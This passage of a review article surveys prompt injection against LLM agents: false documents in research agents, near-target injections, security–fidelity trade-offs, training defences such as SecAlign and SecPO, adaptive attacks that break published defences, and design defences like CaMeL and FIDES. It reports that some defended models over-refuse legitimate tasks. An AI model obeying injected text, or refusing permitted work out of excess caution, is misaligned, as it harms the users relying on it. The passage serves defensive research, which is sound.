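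The document's position in the search results made little difference. The rate was 66.2 per cent when the false document was near the top and 64.5 per cent when it was near the bottom. Adding more false documents had little further effect, much as a small proportion of related distractors caused most of the harm in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The source's apparent authority, the style of the text and the timing mattered more. About 40 per cent of reports adopted the conclusion when the document was there from the start, and the rate was much higher when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

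The models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, had each classified it as misleading. A model can therefore reject a claim when checking it alone but may accept the same claim while working on a long report. Asking the agent to verify evidence and having a second agent check the finished report both lowered the rate, but neither brought it to zero.

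Fabricated evidence can also mislead a model whose only task is to check a claim. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), models judged whether claims were misinformation. With the third round of fabricated evidence in the hard setting, their accuracy fell by 43.8 to 82.5 per cent of its original level.

There is less direct evidence about product recommendations. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that carefully written reviews could lead a shopping agent to make a poor purchase, and that a paper that praises itself could get a better review from an AI reviewer. This is a position paper, and they did not measure either effect. The supplier task in *DRNOISE* is the closest tested case.

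### Instructions that ask for a slightly wrong answer

Some attacks combine an instruction with a falsehood. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls them near-target prompt injections. In its example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and an attacker hides an instruction in the planning notes to write 11 a.m. instead. The result is still an announcement, and almost all of it is correct.

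Gong and colleagues had a model generate such instructions for tasks from ten existing datasets, including question answering, summarisation and code completion. One set of instructions asked for an error and another for something harmful, such as a private phone number or an insecure setting in a program. For comparison, they used ordinary injections with goals unrelated to the task, such as adding an advertisement. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

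| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |

Meta-SecAlign-70B's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. It seems fairly secure by the usual test, but on more than a third of the tasks it gave an incorrect answer the attacker had requested. The attacks did not adapt to each model, and the models ran with reasoning off or set to low where the researchers could choose. The model that wrote the attacks saw the user's request and a correct answer. A real attacker would have to guess both, though a supplier could guess a buyer's request fairly easily.

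Near-target attacks, such as changing a recurring payment from 50 to 51, also succeeded more often than ordinary attacks in simulated agent tasks. Those comparisons are weaker because the researchers counted a near-target attack as successful if the agent made the requested tool call, but judged ordinary attacks by the final state of the simulated environment.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports a similar pattern in industrial paperwork. Five models turned source documents into structured records for six tasks, including safety data sheets, customs forms and supplier quotes. The attacks were injected requests to abandon the models' instructions, omit or falsify information, break the required format or leak confidential details. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1 per cent succeeded. Requests to falsify a fact worked best in every task, succeeding 74 per cent of the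 time on supplier quotes.

The strongest model in the study was a version of Claude Sonnet, which Watson and colleagues call 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. It never followed a request to abandon its instructions, but it falsified information in 45 per cent of trials. GPT-4o, a much older model, followed such requests in 30 per cent of trials and falsified information in 100 per cent.

The figure for Claude may be too high. The researchers measured success by searching the output for the text the attack was meant to produce, so a warning that repeats the false value could count as a successful attack. In one case, Claude reported that a quote contained an instruction to change the price to $0.01 and that it had used the real total of $11,040 instead. In another, it repeated a confidential reference number while warning that the number seemed out of place.

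Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it resembles the corrections people often give a model, telling it that a figure is wrong and asking it to use another. Neither study can show whether a model that writes 11 a.m. treated the hidden text as an instruction or as a fact, but the result is the same for the person who reads the announcement.

### When a defence removes text that the task needs

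One way to reduce the influence of untrusted text is to make models ignore any of it that looks suspicious. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of this approach. Most prompt injection tests record only whether the model followed the injected instruction, so a model that treats the instruction as ordinary text gets the same score as one that discards it.

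The team's test, SecFid, gives the model a task and a document into which the researchers have inserted a question, called a probe. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a passage, and the probe asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that executes the probe answers "California". A model that processes it as text adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The 1,168 examples cover translation, editing, extracting names and counting. Hermon and colleagues define two scores:

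Security = 1 − the share of probes executed

Fidelity = 1 − the share of probes ignored

None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5 per cent, but its security was only 47.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2 per cent for security and 67.7 per cent for fidelity, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.4 and 90.4 per cent. More reasoning raised security by up to 12.6 points on average and left fidelity almost unchanged.

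The next table shows how two defences changed Llama 3.1 8B. SecAlign fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction, and DefensiveTokens puts a few specially trained tokens in front of the input. The percentages need not add up to 100, because a model can translate a question and also answer it.

| Version of the model | Executed | Processed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
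| No defence | 49.1 | 50.2 | 7.7 |
| SecAlign | 0.7 | 67.0 | 26.1 |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |

Both defences almost eliminated execution, but the model's behaviour under each was different. Of the probes that the undefended model had executed, the model with SecAlign processed 54 per cent correctly and ignored 37 per cent. With DefensiveTokens, it processed 27 per cent correctly and ignored 60 per cent.

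Suppose an assistant is comparing quotes, and Supplier B's email includes the sentence "Please add 3,000 euros for delivery". It is phrased as an instruction, but the charge makes B more expensive than A. An assistant that dropped the sentence would report B as the cheapest and give no sign that anything was missing.

Ignoring a probe can be reasonable. A person asked to list the universities in a passage might leave out one that appears only in a stray question. Translation and editing tasks give clearer evidence of mistakes, because the model is supposed to preserve the whole text. SecAlign's 8B model ignored 53.5 per cent of the probes in editing tasks.

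Hermon and colleagues then trained that model further, rewarding it most for processing a probe, less for ignoring one and least for executing one. The training included no editing examples, but the share of probes the model ignored in editing tasks fell to 16.8 per cent, while the share it executed stayed below 1 per cent. Much of the loss in fidelity therefore came from the model's earlier training, and better training can recover it. The probes were fixed in advance, so the experiment does not show whether the improved model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

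The trade-off also appeared in 252 agent scenarios with probes in tool results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack, but their fidelity was only 53.2, 72.6 and 67.1 per cent, respectively.

### Where guidance ends and an attack begins

Documents often contain legitimate guidance, such as the steps in a recipe or a request to add delivery to the price. Researchers disagree about what separates this guidance from an attack.

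One view is that the difference depends on authority. Gong and colleagues hold that untrusted content may inform and guide a task but cannot authorise a departure from what the user and the developer asked for. Qu and colleagues add that a user can delegate authority. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, for example, the recipe's steps are authorised within that scope. This rule is less strict than Wallace and colleagues' simplifying assumption that a model should ignore every instruction in tool output. The rule works well for actions, because an application can often check whether an action departs from the request without knowing whether the document is true. Under this rule, however, the false delivery record isn't an attack on the assistant. Zhu and colleagues similarly treat their false documents as a reliability problem, which agents may face on the open web even if nobody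 is targeting them.

Qu and colleagues also defend a second view, in which text can attack an agent by distorting its judgement without giving it any command. They call the corresponding protection judgement integrity. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on request q after reading data d, and let δ be added text that does not change the correct answer. The agent has judgement integrity if, for every such δ:

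J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here d ⊕ δ is the data d with the text δ added. This condition is much weaker than noninterference, because relevant content may still change the decision. It matches the common intuition that a paper shouldn't get a better review for including self-praise.

The definition of judgement integrity gives a clear result for empty praise but not for a plausible false fact, because the correct answer could be defined in two ways. If the correct choice of supplier depends on how reliably each company really delivers, the false record doesn't change it, and the assistant must resist a lie it can't detect from the quotes. If the correct choice is the best conclusion from the documents available, the false record does change it, and the assistant can be fooled without violating judgement integrity.

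Hermon and colleagues argue that no fixed rule about the text can settle the matter, because the right treatment depends on the task, as in Chang and colleagues' example of a document that asks for a report to be sent. Even an obvious attack belongs in a faithful translation of the document that contains it. When it is unclear whether a passage is an attack, they compare the cost of dropping legitimate text, C_fid, with the cost of following a hostile instruction, C_sec. If α is the probability that the passage is unsafe, the application should remove it when:

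α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If losing a harmless passage costs 100 euros and a hijacked payment costs 9,900, the application should remove any passage with more than a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. If both cost the same, the threshold is 50 per cent.

This calculation allows only keeping the text or removing it. Hermon and colleagues note that real systems have other options, such as keeping the content but giving it no authority. In the delivery record example, that would still leave the false figure in the comparison. The assistant could also report the figure as Supplier C's own claim and check it against the buyer's records of past orders, which Supplier C did not write.

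## How far has training made models resist hostile text?

The assistant needs evidence from outside the quote to check Supplier C's delivery record. A command hidden in the quote is a simpler problem, because the assistant should not act on it however plausible it sounds, and developers can train a model not to. Attack texts that hijack an undefended model most of the time now succeed at most a few per cent of the time against the best-trained models. Attackers who adapt their text to the defence have succeeded far more often, and the first models to resist them reasonably well date from 2026.

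### Training on simulated attacks

To train a model to resist hostile text, a developer needs examples in which trusted and untrusted text conflict, and a way to reward the right response. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on such conflicts in 2024. Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they look official or urgent.

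Academic researchers have published more detail about preference training, which shows the model two answers to the same input and makes one more probable than the other. A leading example is Meta-SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and others released in 2025. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper with the same lead author, describes the method, which starts with an ordinary task and its document and inserts a task from another example into the document as an injection. The original model then does the ordinary task without the injection to get the right answer, and does the injected task by itself to get the hijacked answer. The document goes under a separate role for untrusted data, so the model has a tag to learn from.

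Let O be the odds that the model in training gives the right answer instead of the hijacked one when the injection is present, and let O₀ be the same odds for the original model. Meta-SecAlign adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L = −ln σ(β · ln(O / O₀))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant. The loss falls as O rises above O₀. Comparing the model with its original version keeps training from changing it so much that it loses its other abilities.

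SEP tests whether models keep instructions separate from data. Six fixed attack templates succeeded against the open model Qwen3.6-27B on 98.9 per cent of SEP examples before this training and 2.9 per cent after it.

### Trained delimiters

In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the starting vectors of four new tokens. These tokens mark where the trusted instructions and the untrusted data each begin and end. Training adjusts the vectors until the model gives the same answer with an injection as without one.

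On AlpacaFarm, another set of instruction tasks, fixed attacks succeeded 55 to 94 per cent of the time against four small open models without the new tokens, and never succeeded with them. In Llama-3.1-8B, 33.8 per cent of SEP attacks worked when all four tokens were at the start of the input, but only 3.4 per cent when the tokens were at the boundaries.

Zhao and colleagues also tested five arrangements in which an attacker forges the delimiters, and at most 0.48 per cent of these attacks succeeded. But they had included the same five arrangements in the training, so the result is little evidence of how well the model resists attacks it was not trained on. Other researchers add a learned vector to every token in a message to mark the message's role, and Chen and colleagues note that such designs could be combined with their training method.

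### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a separate classifier before or after it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes both. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

An attack then has to get past both layers. If each missed 10 per cent of attacks independently, together they would miss 1 per cent. But both may miss the same attacks, such as those that look harmless because they are phrased as routine steps in the user's task. The combined miss rate would then be closer to 10 per cent.

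Classifiers have made a large difference in at least one product. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With the first safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
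| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The smallest model with the improved safeguards did better than the strongest model without them, but Anthropic still described a 1 per cent rate as a meaningful risk.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and improves the text after seeing the result of each attempt. They automated these attacks with gradients, with reinforcement learning, and with a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

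Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Meta-SecAlign let through 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a simulation of agents that handle email, travel bookings and bank accounts, but 96 per cent under the adaptive search. Two defences that change only the prompt, one by marking some of the text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data, let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent under the adaptive search. Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time.

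Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool calls, they must have come from the document, so MELON raises an alarm. The search got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without access to its design. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95 per cent of the time by making the injected instruction apply only when the model was not summarising.

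In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets and detailed feedback, including the classifiers' confidence scores, to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A supplier who sends one email gets no such feedback. But if the buyer uses a commercial assistant, the supplier could subscribe to the same product and test attacks on it. The team also considers classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the attacks Google found on the open web.

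### Training against stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign was trained on crude injections that were easy to tell apart from the user's task. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) instead uses injections whose wrong answers look like proper replies to the user. In its example, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, to be answered "true" or "false", and the right answer is "true". A typical Meta-SecAlign injection poses an arithmetic problem whose answer is 98, while LocalAlign has a model write an injection whose answer is "false". LocalAlign's training gives more weight to examples whose wrong answers are closer to the right one.

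On one test set of questions about documents, this reduced the success rate of simple attacks from 45 to 7 per cent, and of an adaptive version from 56 to 9 per cent. The two models in the study have only 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues changed both the attacks and the loss. For each training example, one model proposes eight injections and a second model scores how far each one diverts the model being trained. After 30 rounds of this, the model being trained learns from the strongest of the 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for Llama-3.1-8B. The team reused the same injections to train Qwen3.6-27B in 7 hours on 8 chips.

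SecPO changes the loss to fix a flaw in the comparison with the original model. Suppose the original model favours the hijacked answer by 20 to 1 when the injection is present, and the right answer by 800 to 1 when it is absent. If the model in training has reached even odds with the injection present, its odds of giving the right answer are 20 times better than O₀, the reference odds in Meta-SecAlign's loss. SecPO replaces O₀ with the original model's odds on the clean document, so the same model's odds are 800 times worse than the reference. The training signal for an example is proportional to σ(−β · ln(O / O₀)), where O is the odds for the model in training. With β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the σ term rises from 0.43 to 0.66. The increase is largest for the examples that most easily misled the original model.

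The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on Qwen3.6-27B. In the adaptive tests, the attacker had up to 800 attempts at each task.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SEP, adaptive search | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, adaptive search | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| DTaP, 1,838 strong fixed attacks on agents | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

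On SEP with adaptive search, training on stronger injections with the old loss lowered the attack success rate from 93.7 to 60.9 per cent, and switching to the new loss lowered it to 13.3 per cent. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Attacks that ask for a subtly wrong result, such as a plausible but false diagnosis, succeeded against the trained model in 12.3 per cent of 481 cases, compared with 55.1 per cent for Meta-SecAlign.

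The team ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off and used a search method that attackers could improve on. It also measured success by whether the model ignored injected text altogether, which reduces fidelity when the user's task needs that text.

### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes more of these figures than most companies, but it has changed its tests as the models improved. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, used the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the company has since retired because Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum.

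The Opus 5 card of July 2026 replaced it with one from the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. People competed to attack leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and control of a computer. The organisers chose 1,130 of these attacks, each of which worked across several models.

An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases. The rate was 2.6 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate at 16.5 per cent, compared with 20.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8 for GPT-5.5 and 43.9 for the small GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards.

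These attacks are a fixed collection that nobody adjusted to Opus 5. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed collections can give a false sense of security, and cites Nasr and colleagues.

### How to read a success rate

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 in the browser is a share of attempts, while the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 is a share of scenarios, with 15 attempts at each, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

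If 100 attempts were independent and each had a 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 76 per cent. This calculation uses the same formula as the one for an injected paragraph that the model rereads at every call. The Gray Swan figures show how far actual results depart from it.

| Model | One attempt (%) | 15 attempts, if independent (%) | 15 attempts, reported (%) |
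|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37.6 | 20.0 |

The reported rates are lower, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 14.5 per cent of attempts against Sol succeeded in 6 of the 28 scenarios and none succeeded in the other 22. The overall chance of success would then be 3.1 per cent for a single attempt and 19 per cent for 15 attempts, close to what Anthropic reports. For a hundred attempts it would still be only 21 per cent, whereas the formula for independent attempts gives 96 per cent. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to work out the risk from a persistent attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than either calculation predicts.

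A result of zero needs the same care. If none of n independent trials succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which is roughly 3/n. For 129 trials this is 2.3 per cent. No attack succeeded against the SecPO model in 949 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo, which by this rule puts the rate at no more than about 0.3 per cent. That limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and the adaptive search broke the same model in 7 of 80 cases.

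### Tests by people outside the developer

Chen and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, rebuilt Nasr and colleagues' search and ran it on two commercial models from 2026. They compared the results with those in the later version of Nasr and colleagues' paper and in a 2026 study by Jie Zhang and colleagues. All the tests use AgentDojo, but Zhang's team attacked only banking tasks and combined automated methods with human attackers.

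| Model | Source of the attack figure | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Nasr | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Chen | 93.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nasr | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chen | 95.9 | 90.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zhang | 80.8 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Zhang | 98.5 | 14.3 |

The drop in attack success from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is the strongest sign here that companies have made progress against attackers who adapt, although GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning and GPT-5.2 did not. The progress is uneven, because attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nine times out of ten, even though it completed more of the ordinary tasks than GPT-5.5.

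Small differences in the table could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 failed in 9 of 80 cases (11.3 per cent) and SecPO in 7 (8.8 per cent), but 7 failures in 80 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 17 per cent. Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 failed in 11.3 per cent of cases after up to 800 attempts on AgentDojo, but in 20.8 per cent after only 15 on Gray Swan's scenarios.

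### Is the problem close to solved?

There is a reasonable case that training has made models highly resistant to hostile text, at least in the settings that researchers test. Claude models score close to the maximum on most public benchmarks, and an attacker with 15 proven texts now beats Opus 5 one time in 50. Academic results suggest that this resistance does not require secret methods or enormous budgets. SecPO's training used only text, but its protection carried over to images. On three tests with instructions hidden in images, no attack worked within 1,600 attempts, while the attacks had succeeded against the untrained model 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

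OpenAI took the opposite view in December 2025, when it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The attacks that still beat SecPO fit that comparison, because many present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's documentation listed insecure code among the requirements for passing the tests, and the agent wrote that code while repairing the user's software. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task.

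Chen and colleagues do not consider the problem solved either. They point out that some gains in security have come with refusals of legitimate work. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan according to what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0 per cent, the undefended Qwen3.6-27B 71.7 and GPT-5.5 83.3. Opus 5 scored lower largely because it refused too often. Their definition of success also assumes that the application tells the model which text to trust, and it does not cover false information. For instance, a false bug report that contains no instructions could lead an agent to install an attacker's software.

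Some of the improvement in resistance therefore comes from models getting better at recognising commands that don't belong, and this may well continue. There is much weaker evidence of improvement against text that gives the model a believable reason to act, which would also fool some people. Attacks have become more expensive but are still affordable. SecPO's training raised the average cost of a successful search from about 6 dollars to 35, and an academic group can now run the whole 80-case test for under 200 dollars.

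At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, a hostile email sent to 10,000 purchasing assistants would still succeed against about 20 of them. The damage would depend on limits outside the model, such as whether the assistants need someone's approval to send files to a stranger.

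## What can an application guarantee by its design?

SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a dependable fix called the parameterised query. Suppose a website lets visitors look up suppliers by name. If the program pastes the typed name into a database command, a visitor can end the name early and add a command of their own. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

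A language model has no such placeholder, because instructions and documents reach it as one sequence of tokens. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that comparing the two attacks leads developers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection, which may never exist. He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that someone without privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

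Some researchers are trying to change the model itself so that it can better distinguish data from instructions. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes ASIDE, in which the application specifies which tokens are data and the model rotates their starting vectors by a fixed amount. This gives the model a clearer signal than a role tag does. But the same layers still process data and instructions, so the model has to learn to treat them differently, and nothing guarantees that it always will. Guarantees have to come from ordinary software that controls what the model reads and what happens to its output.

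### Removing what an attack needs

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The natural extension to text from several people is to allow only what all of them may do. For example, no supplier may read its rivals' quotes or send email in the buyer's name, so an assistant that has read the suppliers' emails could not forward the quotes.

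Red Hat repeats a related rule from Tim Kellogg that no agent should combine three risks: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. The purchasing assistant combines all three, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to confidential quotes and can send messages. Removing its email-sending tool would help, as long as the application also stops loading images from web addresses in the assistant's replies. The rule limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it, and Red Hat warns that an input the developer once trusted may later come under an attacker's control.

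An application can also load less untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant that sees the free slots in a calendar but not the event descriptions, where an attacker could hide instructions. A customer service agent can choose from a fixed list of actions and never see their results. These designs work well for narrow tasks, but an assistant that compares quotes has to read the quotes.

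An application can read each untrusted document in a separate context window. In a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, a separate instance of the model, without tools, reads each document and returns a value in a restricted format. For supplier offers, the values could be a price, a delivery time and the percentage of orders delivered on time. Ordinary code checks that each value is a number and ranks the offers. Text in one supplier's email can then change only that supplier's numbers. The researchers conclude the same about résumés. A hostile résumé can raise its own ranking, as an impressive one would, but cannot discredit the other candidates.

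### The supplier comparison under CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, extends this separation to agents that use tools. It combines two models with an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026; a different Nikolaou from the one behind the injectivity theorem) describes how they divide the work. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the results in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.

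For the manager's request, the plan could have four steps:

1. Search the inbox for quotes and open each one.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the price, delivery time and on-time rate in each email.
3. Ask the quarantined model to compare these values and recommend a supplier.
4. Show the answer to the manager.

The table shows what each model call receives, using the invented token counts from the original example.

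| Model call | What is in its window | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model writes the plan | System prompt, tool descriptions and the manager's request (2,060 tokens) | None directly; the interpreter carries out its plan |
| Quarantined model reads quote A | A question and Supplier A's email (700 tokens) | None |
| Quarantined model reads quote B | A question and Supplier B's email (900 tokens) | None |
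| Quarantined model reads quote C | A question and Supplier C's email (2,600 tokens) | None |
| Quarantined model compares | A question and the nine extracted values | None |

Suppose Supplier C's email contains the paragraph that tells the assistant to forward the competing quotes. Only the model call that reads quote C receives it. That call has no email tool and no access to the other quotes, and the plan contains no step that sends anything, so the attack fails even if the model tries to obey.

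A different attack could succeed against the two models alone. Suppose the manager also asks the assistant to send the comparison to a finance contact whose address is somewhere in the inbox. The plan must extract an address and send a message to it, so an attacker who plants a false address can receive the comparison without adding a step to the plan.

CaMeL handles this with a second layer of protection. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and these records. For example, a policy could deny a call that would send confidential quotes to an address that came from an outside email.

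Neither layer stops the false delivery record. The quarantined model correctly extracts the claimed 99 per cent, and the comparison favours Supplier C, even though every step followed the plan and every value had the right format. The interpreter records the figure's source, so the application could at least label it as the supplier's own claim.

The format of the extracted values also matters. If the plan asked for a free-text description of each offer, Supplier C could put a hidden instruction in its description, and the call that compares the offers would read it. That call could not send email, but it could misstate the other suppliers' prices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note a similar limit in an agent that emails a day's schedule to the user's boss, where an injection in the calendar can rewrite the message but not change the recipient.

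### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that does not require a complete plan in advance. The model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, while the software attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If any input to a result is untrusted, so is the result. For the second label, let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. The permitted readers of a combination of x and y are:

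R(x, y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppliers A and C may each read their own quote, and the buyer may read both. Only the buyer may read a comparison of the two.

FIDES checks the labels when the agent tries to act. One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy would stop the agent from sending the comparison to Supplier C, though it doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent.

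Checking where data came from can stop attacks that ordinary system permissions miss. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the model send sensitive data in a plausible message.

If the software applied labels to the whole context window, the first email would make everything after it untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables and shows the model only the variables' names, which keeps the window trusted. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. A policy might allow untrusted text in the body of a message but require a trusted recipient.

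### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Some tasks need the same actions whatever the documents contain. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that solve a task when the data is d. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

Forwarding the three quotes to the finance office is data independent, but ordering from whichever supplier can deliver within five weeks is not, because the agent has to read the quotes to decide what to order.

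A CaMeL plan can include alternative branches, and FIDES lets the quarantined model report a restricted answer to the main model. For example, the main model might see only a yes or no to whether Supplier C can deliver in time. A choice between k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, far too little to contain a hidden instruction. But one bit can still do a lot of damage if the plan places a large order based on it. Supplier C only has to lie about its delivery time to get the order. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that their guarantee allows this influence, called branch steering, because the plan already contained both branches.

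Restricted answers don't help when the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, such as paying a bill using the details in a file. FIDES blocks many banking tasks of this kind by design.

These tasks are also especially easy to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted user requests by how much they specified. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user just told the agent to do what the content said than when the user specified the action. The paper notes that people typically leave some details to the agent.

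### What the proofs cover

Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity as the property that an agent's actions stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. CaMeL has this property because the privileged model writes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch.

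For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of actions on stored data, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two versions of the data look the same to an attacker. The property requires that:

d₁ ≈ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Secret data therefore cannot flow directly into anything the attacker sees, but the attacker may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If the assistant emails Supplier A only when A's quote is the lowest, A learns that its rivals quoted higher prices, even if the email doesn't mention them. Costa and colleagues chose this property over noninterference, which they considered too restrictive for useful agents.

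The proof assumes that the model is deterministic and the labels are accurate. The threat model also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Both can contain an attacker's text, so an application has to make these assumptions true before the guarantee applies.

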